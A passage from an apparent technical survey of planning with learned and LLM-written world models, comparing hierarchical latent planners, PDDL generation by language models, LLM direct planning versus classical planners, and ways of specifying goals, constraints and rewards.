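Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics*, published a different two-level method, ID-WM, in October 2026. Its upper level is a diffusion model, the kind of network that turns random noise into images. Here it turns the current state and some noise into a state that the agent could reach within 25 steps. To train it, Zhou and colleagues add noise to a real later state and have the network predict that noise, with the loss

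‖noise − predicted noise‖².

Different noise leads to different reachable states, so CEM can search over noise instead of actions. It chooses a chain of five subgoals, and a second search with an ordinary predictor finds the actions that lead from one to the next. The planner can exploit this model too, because extreme noise produces unrealistic states. Zhou and colleagues therefore penalize large noise values.

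They tested ID-WM in simulation on Push-T, a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. With exact positions as input and random goals, it succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 21% for a single-level model. With images as input, the task was harder:

| Planner | Goal 25 steps away | 50 steps | 75 steps | Random goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, one level | 84% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
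| Macro-actions | 96% | 46% | 14% | 2% |
| ID-WM | 90% | 60% | 50% | 26% |

The ranking of the two hierarchical methods is less certain than this table suggests. In its own Push-T tests, *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* reports 78% at 50 steps and 61% at 75, both better than ID-WM's results in the table. It also reports higher figures for DINO-WM at those distances than the table does, so the two test set-ups probably differ. In both papers, two levels do much better than one on distant goals.

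### Predicting latent states or pictures

A video generator can also serve as a world model if it takes actions as input, but it has to produce a whole picture, including details that don't matter for the task. Song and colleagues compared their model, LaLa-World, which predicts latent states, with a model based on RAEv2, which generates the future by removing noise in several passes. The conditions were nearly equal. Both models used the same encoder and data, had predictors with about 0.8 billion parameters, and received actions as sentences, such as "move 2 left and 4 up". This format allows one model to learn from many robots and from ordinary captioned videos.

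Each model trained for up to 12 hours on eight H100 chips. LaLa-World's best planning score was 59.4%, compared with 48.0% for the generative model. LaLa-World took two hours to match what the generative model achieved in 12. It also planned 13.9 times as fast as the generative model when the latter used five passes per prediction, and 2.9 times as fast when the latter used one.

The comparison has two weaknesses. LaLa-World started from a trained language model, while the generative model started from a trained image generator. More passes might have helped the generative model, since five worked better than one, but Song and colleagues didn't test 50 because it would have taken about 25 days on eight H100s. Planning with generated video can work. *IRASim* (Zhu, 2025) reports that it raised the overlap between the block and its target in Push-T from 0.637 to 0.961.

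Song and colleagues also compared LaLa-World with earlier models on five simulated tasks. It averaged 72.1%, ahead of DINO-WM at 62.3% and DreamerV3 at 30.2%. DreamerV3's low score is weak evidence of how well Dreamer performs in normal use, because the comparison trained it without rewards and used its model for search.

A latent model can also be a starting point for a policy. After further training on demonstrations, LaLa-World became a policy that solved 97.7% of the tasks in LIBERO, a simulated robotics benchmark. The same network solved 95.7% when it started from the language model alone, so learning to predict the world first helped a little. Planning with LaLa-World solved 40.6% of reaching tasks and 46.9% of placing tasks in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen absent from its training data.

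The survey *World Models* argues that researchers should judge world models more by how much they improve actions for a given amount of computation than by how realistic their predictions look.

### Larger problems in classical planning domains

A PDDL file for deliveries works with any number of trucks and packages. *On Sample-Efficient Generalized Planning via Learned Transition Models* (Gupta, Pallagani and colleagues, 2026) tests whether neural models can also handle problems larger than those they trained on. In the blocks world, for example, the training problems had 4 to 7 blocks and the largest test problems had 9 to 17.

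A vector with a fixed place for each object can't represent extra objects. Gupta and colleagues therefore describe a state by counting patterns of relations, such as how many blocks stand on a block that stands on the table. The length of this description doesn't depend on the number of objects. They trained two kinds of model on it, a neural network with memory (an LSTM) and a collection of decision trees. The table shows the better of the two on the larger problems, next to the best of the earlier networks, which predict actions directly:

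| Domain | Predicting the next state | Predicting actions |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks world | 50% | 13% |
| VisitAll (visiting every cell of a grid) | 100% | 64% |
| Gripper | 42% | 79% |
| Logistics | 0% | 0% |

Elsewhere, the paper gives its Gripper result as 25%, but both figures are below 79%. With fixed places for objects, the models solved none of the larger problems in three domains and at most 16% of them in VisitAll. The models that predict states were much smaller than the competing models, and nine training problems were enough for the blocks world.

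However, the method relies heavily on a hand-written domain model. A standard planner used one to produce the training plans. At test time, the system uses the real action schemas to list every state it can reach in one step, then picks the one closest to the network's prediction. Every action is therefore valid, even if the prediction is poor. The network is closer to a policy or to search advice than to a world model, because it takes the current state and the goal as input, without an action, and predicts the next state in a good plan.

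Even when their actions were guaranteed to be valid, the learned models solved none of the larger problems in Logistics, where trucks and aeroplanes carry packages between cities. Gupta and colleagues suspect that predicting one step at a time doesn't capture how the stages of a delivery depend on each other. The problems were also hard for Fast Downward, a classical planner with the full domain model, which solved 26% of them within a minute each when set to look for the shortest plan.

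## Language models as a source of domain knowledge

MuZero and DreamerV3 learned from experience in the environments they had to predict. A language model learns mostly from text, including many descriptions of how people drive trucks, run kitchens and operate elevators. Someone without delivery records can therefore still ask a language model what must be true before a worker can load a package.

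There are two main ways to plan with this knowledge. The language model can write the domain model and leave the search to a planner, or it can produce the plan itself.

### Writing PDDL from a description

Guan, Valmeekam and colleagues, in *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, tried the first approach with GPT-4 in May 2023. They described actions in English, one at a time, for a household robot, a delivery domain and a domain about changing tyres. For each action, GPT-4 produced parameters, preconditions and effects. It started with no predicates, created them as it went, and could reuse them for later actions. Guan and colleagues then repeated the process with the complete list of predicates. This helped because the actions GPT-4 wrote before the one for opening furniture could leave out the possibility that furniture was closed.

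People who knew PDDL found 59 errors in the 41 actions GPT-4 wrote. Three were syntax errors, and the other 56 were factual errors, such as missing preconditions and effects. GPT-4 corrected all 56 when people explained its mistakes in English, which took 59 messages. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model, made more than 350 errors.

With the corrected files, the planner Fast Downward solved 95% of 27 household tasks and all 21 delivery tasks. GPT-4 without a planner solved 15% of the household tasks and none of the deliveries. The planner failed only where GPT-4 had mistranslated the goal. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood tested six newer models on this step in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026), and the models translated goals correctly more than 92% of the time.

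Guan and colleagues concluded that language models couldn't do the search that planning requires, but might be better suited to supplying world models. Their method saved people most of the writing, but somebody still had to read all 41 actions and find the mistakes.

### How PDDLCoder works

Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026), in *PDDLCoder*, removed the human reviewer. Their program, published in August 2026, starts from a short English description of a domain and a problem. The description names the actions and objects but gives no predicates, preconditions or effects. A language model then works on the PDDL files much as a coding agent works on software, with tools for four jobs:

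1. Writing. The model creates a domain file and a problem file, and can read and edit them later.
2. Syntax checking. The validator VAL reports errors with their line numbers, and the editing tool rejects any change that would introduce one. Fast Downward's first stage, which translates the files for its own use, provides a stricter check.
3. Trial planning. Fast Downward searches for a plan for up to a minute. If the files allow no plan, the tool returns clues, such as how many facts and actions the planner could reach.
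4. Criticism. A separate prompt asks a language model whether the plan makes sense. This critic receives the English description and the plan but not the PDDL, so it has to judge the actions by what they would do in the world.

The model chooses which tool to use next, so it can return from criticism to writing several times. It stops when it judges the files good enough or after 50 rounds.

Laule and colleagues tested the final plans in simulators whose rules the program never received. A plan counted only if every action was possible and the last state met the goal. The 106 test problems came from four domains, about elevators, satellites, the Tower of Hanoi, and a robot arm that sorts rings onto pegs. All the methods in this table used the same language model, DeepSeek v4 Flash:

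| Method | What does the search | Problems solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDDLCoder | planner | 95 | 89.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | language model | 79 | 74.5% |
| ISR-LLM | language model | 74 | 69.8% |
| NL2Plan, adapted | planner | 48 | 45.3% |
| VML_PDDL, adapted | planner | 37 | 34.9% |

The two earlier PDDL generators, NL2Plan and VML_PDDL, did worse than asking the language model directly for a plan. Syntax errors were a large part of the reason. NL2Plan produced unreadable files for 34 problems and VML_PDDL for 52, while PDDLCoder produced none. PDDLCoder's advantage over direct planning was clearest on large problems. It solved the largest problem in the test, while step-by-step reasoning failed on every problem with more than 100 objects.

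The order of the tools mattered too. When Laule and colleagues gave the model the same tools in a fixed sequence, it solved only 60 problems, though they didn't give the two versions equal budgets.

The 89.6% comes from a single run with one language model. With Gemma 4 31b, PDDLCoder solved 65 problems, only four more than NL2Plan, and with Llama 4 Scout it solved none. Three of the four domains have also long been popular with planning researchers, so the language models' training data may have included PDDL for them. PDDLCoder wrote a new domain file for each problem, so the test doesn't show whether any of these files would work for a whole family of problems, which is much of the reason for having a domain file.

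PDDLCoder also uses many more tokens (words or parts of words) than step-by-step reasoning. It averaged about 173,000 input tokens and 33,000 output tokens per problem, compared with about 2,500 and 7,400 for step-by-step reasoning.

### Valid, solvable and wrong

One of the ring problems shows why PDDLCoder needs a critic. The problem has five pegs and four rings, and each ring has to end up on the peg of its own colour. In PDDLCoder's first version of the domain, the robot could pick up a ring if it was at the peg that held the ring and its gripper was empty. The syntax was correct, and Fast Downward found an 11-step plan.

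The plan puts the yellow ring on the yellow peg, where the green ring still is, and then takes the green ring out from underneath. The file allows this because the language model that wrote it left out the precondition that no other ring may be on top of the ring being moved. A validator would accept the plan, but in the simulator the robot would pick up the yellow ring, which is on top, and carry it to the green peg.

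The critic detected the problem, and the model repaired the domain by allowing only one ring on each peg. The new plan had 15 steps and worked. But the repaired domain is still inaccurate, because rings can be stacked on real pegs. The repair happened to be harmless here because one of the five pegs was free.

Suppose there are only three pegs and three rings. The blue ring is on the red peg, the red ring on the green peg and the green ring on the blue peg. With stacking, five moves are enough:

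1. Put the red ring on top of the blue ring, on the red peg.
2. Put the green ring on the green peg.
3. Put the red ring on top of the green ring.
4. Put the blue ring on the blue peg.
5. Put the red ring on the red peg.

In the repaired domain, every peg is full at the start, so the robot can lift a ring but can only put it back where it was. A complete planner would report that no plan exists. The first version of the file was too permissive and the second is too strict, but both are valid PDDL and allow a plan for the original problem.

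GPT-4 had made a similar mistake in 2023. Its action for picking up an object from a piece of furniture lacked the precondition that nothing be stacked on the object, even though GPT-4 could have expressed this with an existing predicate.

PDDLCoder solved 28 of the 30 ring problems with the critic and 12 without it. Step-by-step reasoning solved 29, so the language model could produce workable plans for the rings even though it often failed to write down the rule that makes them work. One likely reason is that a person or a language model tends to plan in ordinary ways and may never try to pull out a ring from under another. A planner tries any action the file allows, so it can exploit a missing precondition just as the cross-entropy method exploits a neural model's mistakes.

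The critic isn't reliable either. Nine of PDDLCoder's 11 failures were plans that its own files allowed but the simulator didn't. There were 31 such plans with Gemma.

*Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) uses landmarks and known plans for some problems to guide a search through possible domain files. Landmarks are facts that every plan for a problem must make true at some point. Known plans are stronger evidence than a critic's opinion, but people have to supply both the plans and the landmarks. LLM-DMGR, from *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (2026), checks each action separately before refining the domain at the level of whole plans.

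### Comparing the rules themselves

A test that only runs the plans can miss errors such as the ban on stacking. *Text2World* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead compares each generated domain file with one that people wrote. The benchmark tests language models on 101 domains. Each domain's description gives the predicates and the parameters of each action, but the model must work out the preconditions and effects.

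The best of the 16 models they tested in early 2025 was DeepSeek-R1. The table shows its results without help and after up to three attempts to fix syntax errors. The F1 scores measure how well its preconditions and effects match the reference files:

| Measure | No corrections | Up to three corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Files that a validator accepts | 72.3% | 89.1% |
| F1, preconditions | 57.6% | 65.0% |
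| F1, effects | 58.8% | 67.3% |

These scores appear to count a rejected file as zero. If so, preconditions scored about 80% on average in files that were acceptable from the start (57.6 divided by 72.3), and about 44% in files that became acceptable only after corrections. Fixing the syntax made more files usable, but many of the corrected files had poor rules.

Most of the models' mistakes were missing preconditions or effects. The models scored higher when the descriptions stated these explicitly, so part of the difficulty was working out unstated rules rather than writing PDDL. When Hu and colleagues asked a language model to find errors in generated rules, it agreed with human reviewers only slightly more than chance, scoring 0.10 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

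Comparison with a reference file can also mislead, because a file with different but equivalent rules loses points. Laule and colleagues tested only the plans for this reason, but they then counted the one-ring rule as a success. Neither test alone can establish that a domain model is right.

Hu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Agent2World*, try to find errors in the rules before anyone uses them. Their system gives language models three roles. A researcher searches the web for details missing from the description, a developer writes the world model, and two testers look for faults. One tester writes small automatic tests, for instance to check that an action has the right effect. The other tries to carry out tasks in the simulated world, which can reveal goals that are impossible to reach. The developer then revises the model and the testers test it again.

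Using the small model GPT-4.1-mini, Agent2World produced acceptable files for 93.1% of the Text2World domains, with an average F1 score of 75.4%. When the same model wrote each file in one go, the figures were 45.5% and 38.5%. The text of these files was slightly closer to the reference files, so textual similarity is weak evidence that a domain model works.

The records of successful repairs can also serve as training data. Within Agent2World, the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B produced acceptable files for 27.7% of the domains before training on 1,526 of these records and 44.6% afterward.

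### World models written as program code

A language model can also write the world model as an ordinary program that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. The program can use loops, arithmetic and any other feature of its programming language, so it can describe acceleration or a bouncing ball, which PDDL handles badly or not at all.

A planner can't easily inspect a task written as a program, so it can't estimate the distance to the goal by ignoring deletions. It can only run the program and observe its output, as with a neural predictor. *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) addresses this by having a language model write the distance estimate too. Both the task and the estimate are written in Rust, and the method can solve tasks that existing planning languages can't express.

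Agent2World's developer also wrote programs for 18 simulated environments, many of them physical. The table gives the accuracy of the programs' predictions, and the score of a planner that used them. A planning score of 0 means no better than random actions, and 1 means as good as planning with the real environment:

| Method and type of action | Prediction accuracy | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
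| Agent2World, separate choices | 0.917 | 0.833 |
| GIF-MCTS, separate choices | 0.914 | 0.684 |
| Agent2World, continuous quantities | 0.358 | 0.305 |
| GIF-MCTS, continuous quantities | 0.275 | 0.181 |

On tasks with discrete actions, such as left or right, Agent2World and the earlier method GIF-MCTS predicted almost equally well, but Agent2World's programs were much better for planning. Some errors evidently matter more than others, since a program can be right about nearly every step and still be useless if it is wrong about the step that leads to the goal. Removing the tester that writes automatic tests lowered Agent2World's planning score by 0.447.

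Both methods did badly when actions were continuous quantities such as forces. Text describes in general terms how a leg pushes off the ground, but an accurate simulation needs exact masses, friction and timing. Neural models that learn from recordings have an advantage here because the recordings contain these details.

Agent2World also wrote 32 text games from descriptions. About 90% of them ran properly, but only about 15% could be won, according to an automatic evaluation by GPT-4o. Like the first ring domain, most of these programs passed the technical checks but didn't describe a world in which the task made sense.

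### Planning without a planner

When a language model produces the plan itself, nobody needs to extract its knowledge first. For several years this worked badly. GPT-4's scores of 15% and 0% in the tests by Guan and colleagues were typical, and several researchers argued in 2023 and 2024 that language models cannot plan. As late as March 2025, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp wrote in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* that these models "fail to plan reliably", even with a detailed definition of the task.

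The same three researchers, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, have since overturned that conclusion. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025, updated 2026), they tested language models and classical planners on 360 new problems from eight competition domains. The problems were far harder than those in earlier tests of language models. Their blocks world problems had up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in one popular benchmark.

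Each language model received the complete domain and problem files in PDDL, two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools. VAL then checked the plan, and an invalid plan counted as a failure. The classical planners had up to 30 minutes per problem.

The researchers repeated the test with every name replaced by a random string. These are the numbers of problems solved:

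| System | Type | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | language model | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | planner | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | language model | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar | planner | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | language model | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | planner | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | language model | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | language model | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | language model | 0 | 0 |

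Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 problems, more than Scorpion Maidu, which won a track of the 2023 planning competition. Some valid plans from the leading language models had several hundred steps, and one by GPT-5 had 1,729. Language models are improving quickly and Gemini 3.1 Pro is no longer the newest, so its result probably understates what they can do now.

The totals don't show how much results differed between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 problems about making sandwiches for children with allergies, while the best planner solved 31. But on problems about planetary rovers, it solved 16 and the best planner solved 34. The planners also have different strengths from one another. Running all three on every problem would solve at least 253, more than Gemini 3.1 Pro's 245, but could take three times as long as running one.

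A language model may produce an invalid plan or fail to find a plan that exists. VAL can filter out the invalid plans, but when the model finds no plan, the problem may still have one.

### What the random names reveal

In the delivery domain, replacing names with random strings might turn `truck` into `qzv` and `load` into `bwk`. The rules stay the same, so a classical planner's results don't change. A language model, however, can no longer use what it learned about trucks and loading from other text, and has to work from the rules alone.

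The fall from 245 to 231 therefore measures how much meaningful names helped Gemini 3.1 Pro when it already had all the rules. The fall was about 6%, compared with 26% for GPT-5 and 41% for DeepSeek-R1. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) gradually replaced the predicate names in the blocks world. The share of valid plans from the language model it tested fell from 67.5% to 40.0%. The model never refused to answer, but more of its actions were malformed or impossible.

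Some of these differences may be due to chance, since each model had only one attempt per problem. Half of Gemini 3.1 Pro's net loss came from a single domain, in which robots paint floor tiles. It solved 25 of those problems with ordinary names and 18 with random ones. In a transport domain, it solved four more problems with random names.

Random names also don't remove everything a model might remember. In four of the eight domains, Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it often recognised the domain from its structure, such as a grid on which an agent pushes boxes. In the other four, it never identified the domain. It still solved 134 problems there with random names, compared with 141 with the ordinary names, so memory of published puzzles can't explain most of those solutions.

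Although the drop was small, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more reasoning when the names were random and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens.

Every model received the PDDL, in which people had already chosen the predicates and written all the preconditions and effects. The language model replaced the planner, but the domain knowledge still came from people. In Laule and colleagues' test of direct planning, the language model had only an English description and had to supply the rules itself. DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 74.5% of the problems that way, but those problems were different and mostly smaller, so the two results can't be compared directly.

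### The cost of each plan

A language model needs far more computing power than a classical planner. The classical planners ran on one processor core with 8 GiB of memory and typically solved a problem in seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that the language models used orders of magnitude more energy and time, even when they solved as many problems as the planners.

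If a company already has a correct PDDL file, it makes sense to try a planner first and use a language model only if the planner fails. Choosing between them in advance is harder. Debnath and colleagues found that the additive heuristic, which sums estimates of how hard each precondition is to achieve, ranks problems well by the length of their shortest plans and needs no training. But a language model's success also depends on the names in the file, so this ranking can't fully predict which problems the model will solve.

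### Search advice for less than a dollar

It takes less computation to use the language model once per domain, to write the kind of search advice that people wrote for TLPlan and SHOP2. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa and colleagues gave language models a domain file, two sample problems and examples of heuristics for two other domains, and asked for a Python program that estimates how many actions remain to reach the goal from any state. They collected 25 programs per domain, tested them all on training problems and kept the best.

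For the blocks world, DeepSeek-R1 wrote a heuristic that adds 1 to its estimate for each misplaced block, plus 2 for every block on top of it. A misplaced block under three others therefore adds 7. The estimate can be too high, but it still guides the search usefully.

The table shows how many of 720 test problems each heuristic solved. FF's heuristic is a standard one that ignores deletions:

| Heuristic | Planner's language | Problems solved |
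|---|---|---|
| FF | Python | 243 |
| DeepSeek-R1's programs | Python | 373 |
| FF | C++ | 295 |
| Best standard heuristic tested | C++ | 324 |
| Best earlier learned heuristic | C++ | 371 |

DeepSeek-R1's programs did best even though Python runs much more slowly than C++. Generating them cost about 77 cents per domain. One of the largest gains was in a domain where an agent collects spanners to tighten nuts, and each spanner works only once. FF's heuristic ignores deletions, so it counts one spanner as enough for all the nuts. DeepSeek-R1's program assigns a different spanner to each nut, and it solved 70 of 90 problems, compared with 30 for FF's heuristic. Its program for the floor-painting problems did worse than FF's heuristic, solving four instead of ten.

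Using a language model for search advice is less risky than asking it for a domain file or a plan, because bad advice can't make an invalid plan look valid.

DeepSeek-R1's heuristics don't help to find the shortest plan, because that requires estimates that are never too high. In *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning*, Phung, Drexler and colleagues (2026) instead had a language model write a program that chooses how to simplify each problem. The planner calculates its estimates from the simplified versions, which guarantees that the estimates are never too high. In several domains, the resulting heuristics solved as many problems as the best general ones.

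In *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, Gestrin and Seipp (2026) produced heuristics that work in any domain. Language models repeatedly rewrote C++ programs, and the system kept versions that were especially accurate or fast. Each run had 320 rounds and cost about $16 to $33. On eight domains that the system hadn't used for development, the best program solved more problems than the strongest human-designed heuristic. Runs that started from an almost empty heuristic produced better programs than runs that started from the FF heuristic.

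A language model can also write a program that produces plans directly for a whole domain. *GenePlan* (Murray, Dervovic and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to develop such programs for an average of $1.82 per domain. The programs scored 0.91 on a measure that rewards short plans, close to the 0.93 of leading planners, and took about half a second per problem. Unlike a heuristic, such a program can return an invalid plan, so a validator still has to check each one.

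## Where goals and constraints come from when the dynamics are learned

A complete record of a truck's trips shows what happens when someone drives to B, but not whether the company wanted the truck there. A learned world model doesn't supply the goal either. MuZero learned how positions change, but the game program still had to supply the result of each game. Latent planners need an image of the goal before they can search.

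Suppose the company's requirement is "deliver the package to C and never enter B after dark". The package is waiting in B, so the truck has to fetch it by day. There are several ways to state this:

| Form | The requirement in that form | What people have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| PDDL goal | the package is in C at the end | a predicate for location |
| PDDL3 constraint | the truck is never in B while it is dark | a fact for darkness, and a clock |
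| PDDL3 preference | the same, with a penalty for breaking it | the size of the penalty |
| Reward function | +100 for unloading in C, −50 for each arrival in B after dark | a number for everything that matters |
| Goal image | a photograph of the package in C | a picture of something that hasn't happened yet |
| Instruction | the sentence itself | a person or program to interpret it |

### Goals, constraints and preferences in PDDL

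The goal `(at package1 C)` covers only the first half of the requirement because it applies only to the final state, which is the same whether the truck visited B at noon or at midnight.

PDDL3 can also state the second half. Gerevini and Long (2006), in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, describe operators such as `always`, `sometime` and `within`, which apply to the whole sequence of states:

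```
(:goal (at package1 C))
(:constraints
  (always (not (and (dark) (at truck1 B)))))
```

The delivery file has no `dark` predicate and no clock, so someone has to add a fact that becomes true at, say, six o'clock, and give each action a duration. Without durations, a limit such as `within 10` counts steps instead of hours.

Even then, the formula doesn't quite match the sentence. A truck that arrives in B at five and is still loading at six violates the formula, although it didn't enter after dark. PDDL3 constraints can refer to facts about states but not to actions, so to forbid only arrivals, someone has to add either a fact that records them or a precondition on `move`.

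If the truck can't get in and out of B before dark, this constraint leaves no valid plan. A preference lets the planner break the rule at a price:

```
(:constraints
  (preference curfew
    (always (not (and (dark) (at truck1 B))))))
(:metric minimize
  (+ (total-time) (* 10 (is-violated curfew))))
```

If time is in hours and waiting until morning adds 12 of them, the planner will send the truck into B at night, because the penalty is only 10. A penalty of 20 would prevent this, but not if the only alternative took 30 hours longer. Gerevini and Long concede that the right weight can be impossible to determine, since it has to exceed any cost the planner might save. They suggest minimising

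violation + (1 − 1 / total time)

when a constraint should always take priority over time. The part in brackets is always less than 1, so no saving of time can make up for a violation.

PDDL3.0 also records only whether a plan violates a preference, not how badly. The penalty is the same whether the truck spends one minute in B after dark or the whole night. With ten trucks, the position of a bracket determines whether the planner counts one violation for the whole fleet or one for each truck that breaks the rule.

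### Rewards and how they go wrong

A reward function gives a number for each step, and the system looks for behaviour with the highest total. Suppose the truck earns 100 whenever someone unloads the package in C, and loses 1 for each hour and 50 for each arrival in B after dark. This counts every violation and penalises only arrivals, but the truck will still break the rule if waiting would lose it more than 50. Waiting 12 hours loses 12, so the truck waits. If the company later raises the hourly penalty to 5 to speed up deliveries, waiting loses 60 and the truck drives into B at night.

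Because every unloading earns 100 points, a worker can keep scoring after the delivery by loading the package and unloading it again. Each round takes two actions and uses no fuel, so the highest-scoring plan is to repeat this for as long as possible.

A goal formula that omits a condition usually does less damage than an exploitable reward. A planner whose only goal is `(at package1 C)` has no reason to seek out B at night, and may go there only when the shortest plan includes it. Most deliveries could be fine, which also makes the omission hard to notice. An exploitable reward steers the search towards the flaw, and a better optimiser will find it more reliably, but the resulting behaviour, such as a truck repeatedly unloading the same package, is easy to spot.

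Some requirements don't fit into a reward at all if the reward depends only on the current state and action, which is the standard assumption. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that such tasks exist for each of three ways of defining a task. A small example shows why. Suppose a truck passes through A and then B, and may use the left lane in both cities or the right lane in both, but must not switch. Let L and R be the rewards for the two lanes in each city. Both permitted routes should score higher than both forbidden ones, but

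(L_A + L_B) + (R_A + R_B) = (L_A + R_B) + (R_A + L_B).

The permitted routes together have the same total reward as the forbidden ones, so they can't both be better. Adding the first lane to the state would solve this, provided someone notices that it's missing. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows exactly when a Markovian reward can express certain multi-objective and risk-averse tasks.

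In practice, people often adjust rewards until the behaviour looks right. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reviewed ten papers on driving. All eight research teams that described how they had designed their rewards had used trial and error. Only one of the ten papers fully specified its reward and the related settings. The review found no research on the consequences of designing rewards by trial and error. A reward designed this way is likely to suit the situations its designers tested and fail in others.

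### Pictures and sentences

A photograph of the package in C shows nothing about B or the time of day during the trip. It also includes details irrelevant to the delivery. If someone took it at noon with the truck parked on the left, a planner that compares latent states may try to reproduce the sunlight and the parking position. It could then score a night delivery worse than leaving the package on the truck until noon. A second photograph, of the truck in B at night, could show a situation to avoid, but not whether the problem is the truck, the city or the hour.

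An instruction in ordinary language includes both halves of the requirement. It doesn't specify when dark begins, whether a truck already in B may stay there, or whether the rule matters more than the delivery. Some learned policies accept instructions directly, but a classical planner needs a person or program to translate them into a formula.

Balyo and colleagues tested this translation with 90 goals, mostly instructions for testing video games. Employees of their company, Filuta AI, wrote the goals, and people who had never used PDDL wrote more than half of them. Of the 90 goals, 45 could be expressed in the PDDL domain supplied with them. For the other 45, the correct response was that no formula was possible. One of these was "harvest 10000 resources within 20 minutes of gameplay", which classical PDDL can't express because it has no clock.

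| Model | Correct | Formula for an inexpressible goal | No formula for an expressible goal | Invalid syntax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 94% | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| o3 | 93% | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93% | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 4 | 2 | 0 |

All six models date from 2025, so newer ones may well do better. The percentages correspond to 33 errors, 18 of which were formulas for goals that the domain couldn't express. The few errors missing from the table were probably formulas with the wrong meaning. The prompt had produced many more formulas for inexpressible goals until the researchers added examples of why a goal might be inexpressible.

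These errors are the most dangerous kind for the truck. In a domain without `dark`, a model should report that the requirement can't be expressed. If it returns `(at package1 C)`, the planner will find a valid plan and nobody will learn that the rule about B was dropped. The test was lenient in one respect, since it counted any refusal of an inexpressible goal as correct, whatever reason the model gave.

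Omissions are more common when a language model has to write the whole problem file, including the objects, initial facts and metric to optimise, as well as the goal. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, gave this task to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model. On 60 problems with numbers or durations, 73% of its files passed every automatic check, including a review by a language model, but only 7% matched the reference file. Typical errors were missing metrics and incomplete starting values. Matching a reference file is a strict test, as with Text2World, but the researchers checked 24 of the reviewing model's verdicts by hand and agreed with only 13.

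### Learning constraints from what experts avoid

Experienced drivers may follow rules that nobody has written down, and a program could try to infer them from the drivers' records. But if no driver has ever driven to B after dark, there are at least three possible explanations: the company may forbid it, a locked gate may make it impossible, or another route may be quicker.

SAM isn't designed to separate these. Suppose its vocabulary includes `dark`. If no recorded trip took place at night, SAM keeps "not dark" as a precondition of `move`, which rules out night driving everywhere. If drivers visited other cities at night, SAM deletes that precondition and loses the rule about B, because `move` has the same preconditions for every city.

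A widely used method comes from Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It starts with a model of what is possible and a reward that the experts are supposed to be maximising. It assumes that experts usually choose well but not perfectly, so that the probability of a route is

P(route) = e^(reward of route) / Z,

where Z is the sum of e^(reward) over all possible routes. The algorithm then looks for bans that would make the recorded behaviour more likely.

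Suppose a larger map has three routes to C, drivers lose one point per hour, and all ten recorded night trips went through D:

| Route | Hours | Predicted share without bans | Predicted share if B is banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| through B | 2 | 73% | 0% |
| through D | 3 | 27% | 99.3% |
| through E | 8 | 0.2% | 0.7% |

Banning B raises the chance that all ten trips go through D from about 2 in a million to about 94%. At each step, the algorithm adds the ban that removes the most predicted probability without ruling out any recorded trip. It stops when another ban would barely improve the fit, which it measures by the KL divergence between recorded and predicted behaviour. Here, banning B lowers the divergence by 1.31, and then banning E lowers it by only another 0.007. Scobee and Sastry used a threshold of 0.1, so the algorithm would ban only B.

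The method can therefore distinguish a forbidden route from an inefficient one, but only if the reward is right. If the drivers go through D because they like a café there, the algorithm will wrongly infer that B is forbidden. It also doesn't distinguish what is forbidden from what is impossible. In Scobee and Sastry's example, a speed limit keeps a car from exceeding 100 km/h and its engine keeps it from accelerating faster than 4 m/s², and both count as constraints. The difference matters when the law changes or the car gets a new engine. People who write PDDL3 can keep the two apart by putting physical limits in preconditions and legal rules in the constraints.

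Scobee and Sastry tested the method on a simulated 9×9 grid with 100 demonstrations. It found constraints on places, actions and features of the ground. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left because the goal was to the right, so demonstrations would rarely have included that move even without the ban. They also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle, and used earlier walks without the obstacle to estimate the reward. The method detected the obstacle, though not every square of it, and wrongly marked three other squares.

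Every demonstration has to obey the constraint, since a single violation stops the algorithm from learning it. People also have to limit which constraints the algorithm can consider, because if it could ban any combination of states and actions, the best explanation would always be that everything the experts didn't do is forbidden.

### More demonstrations and unknown rewards

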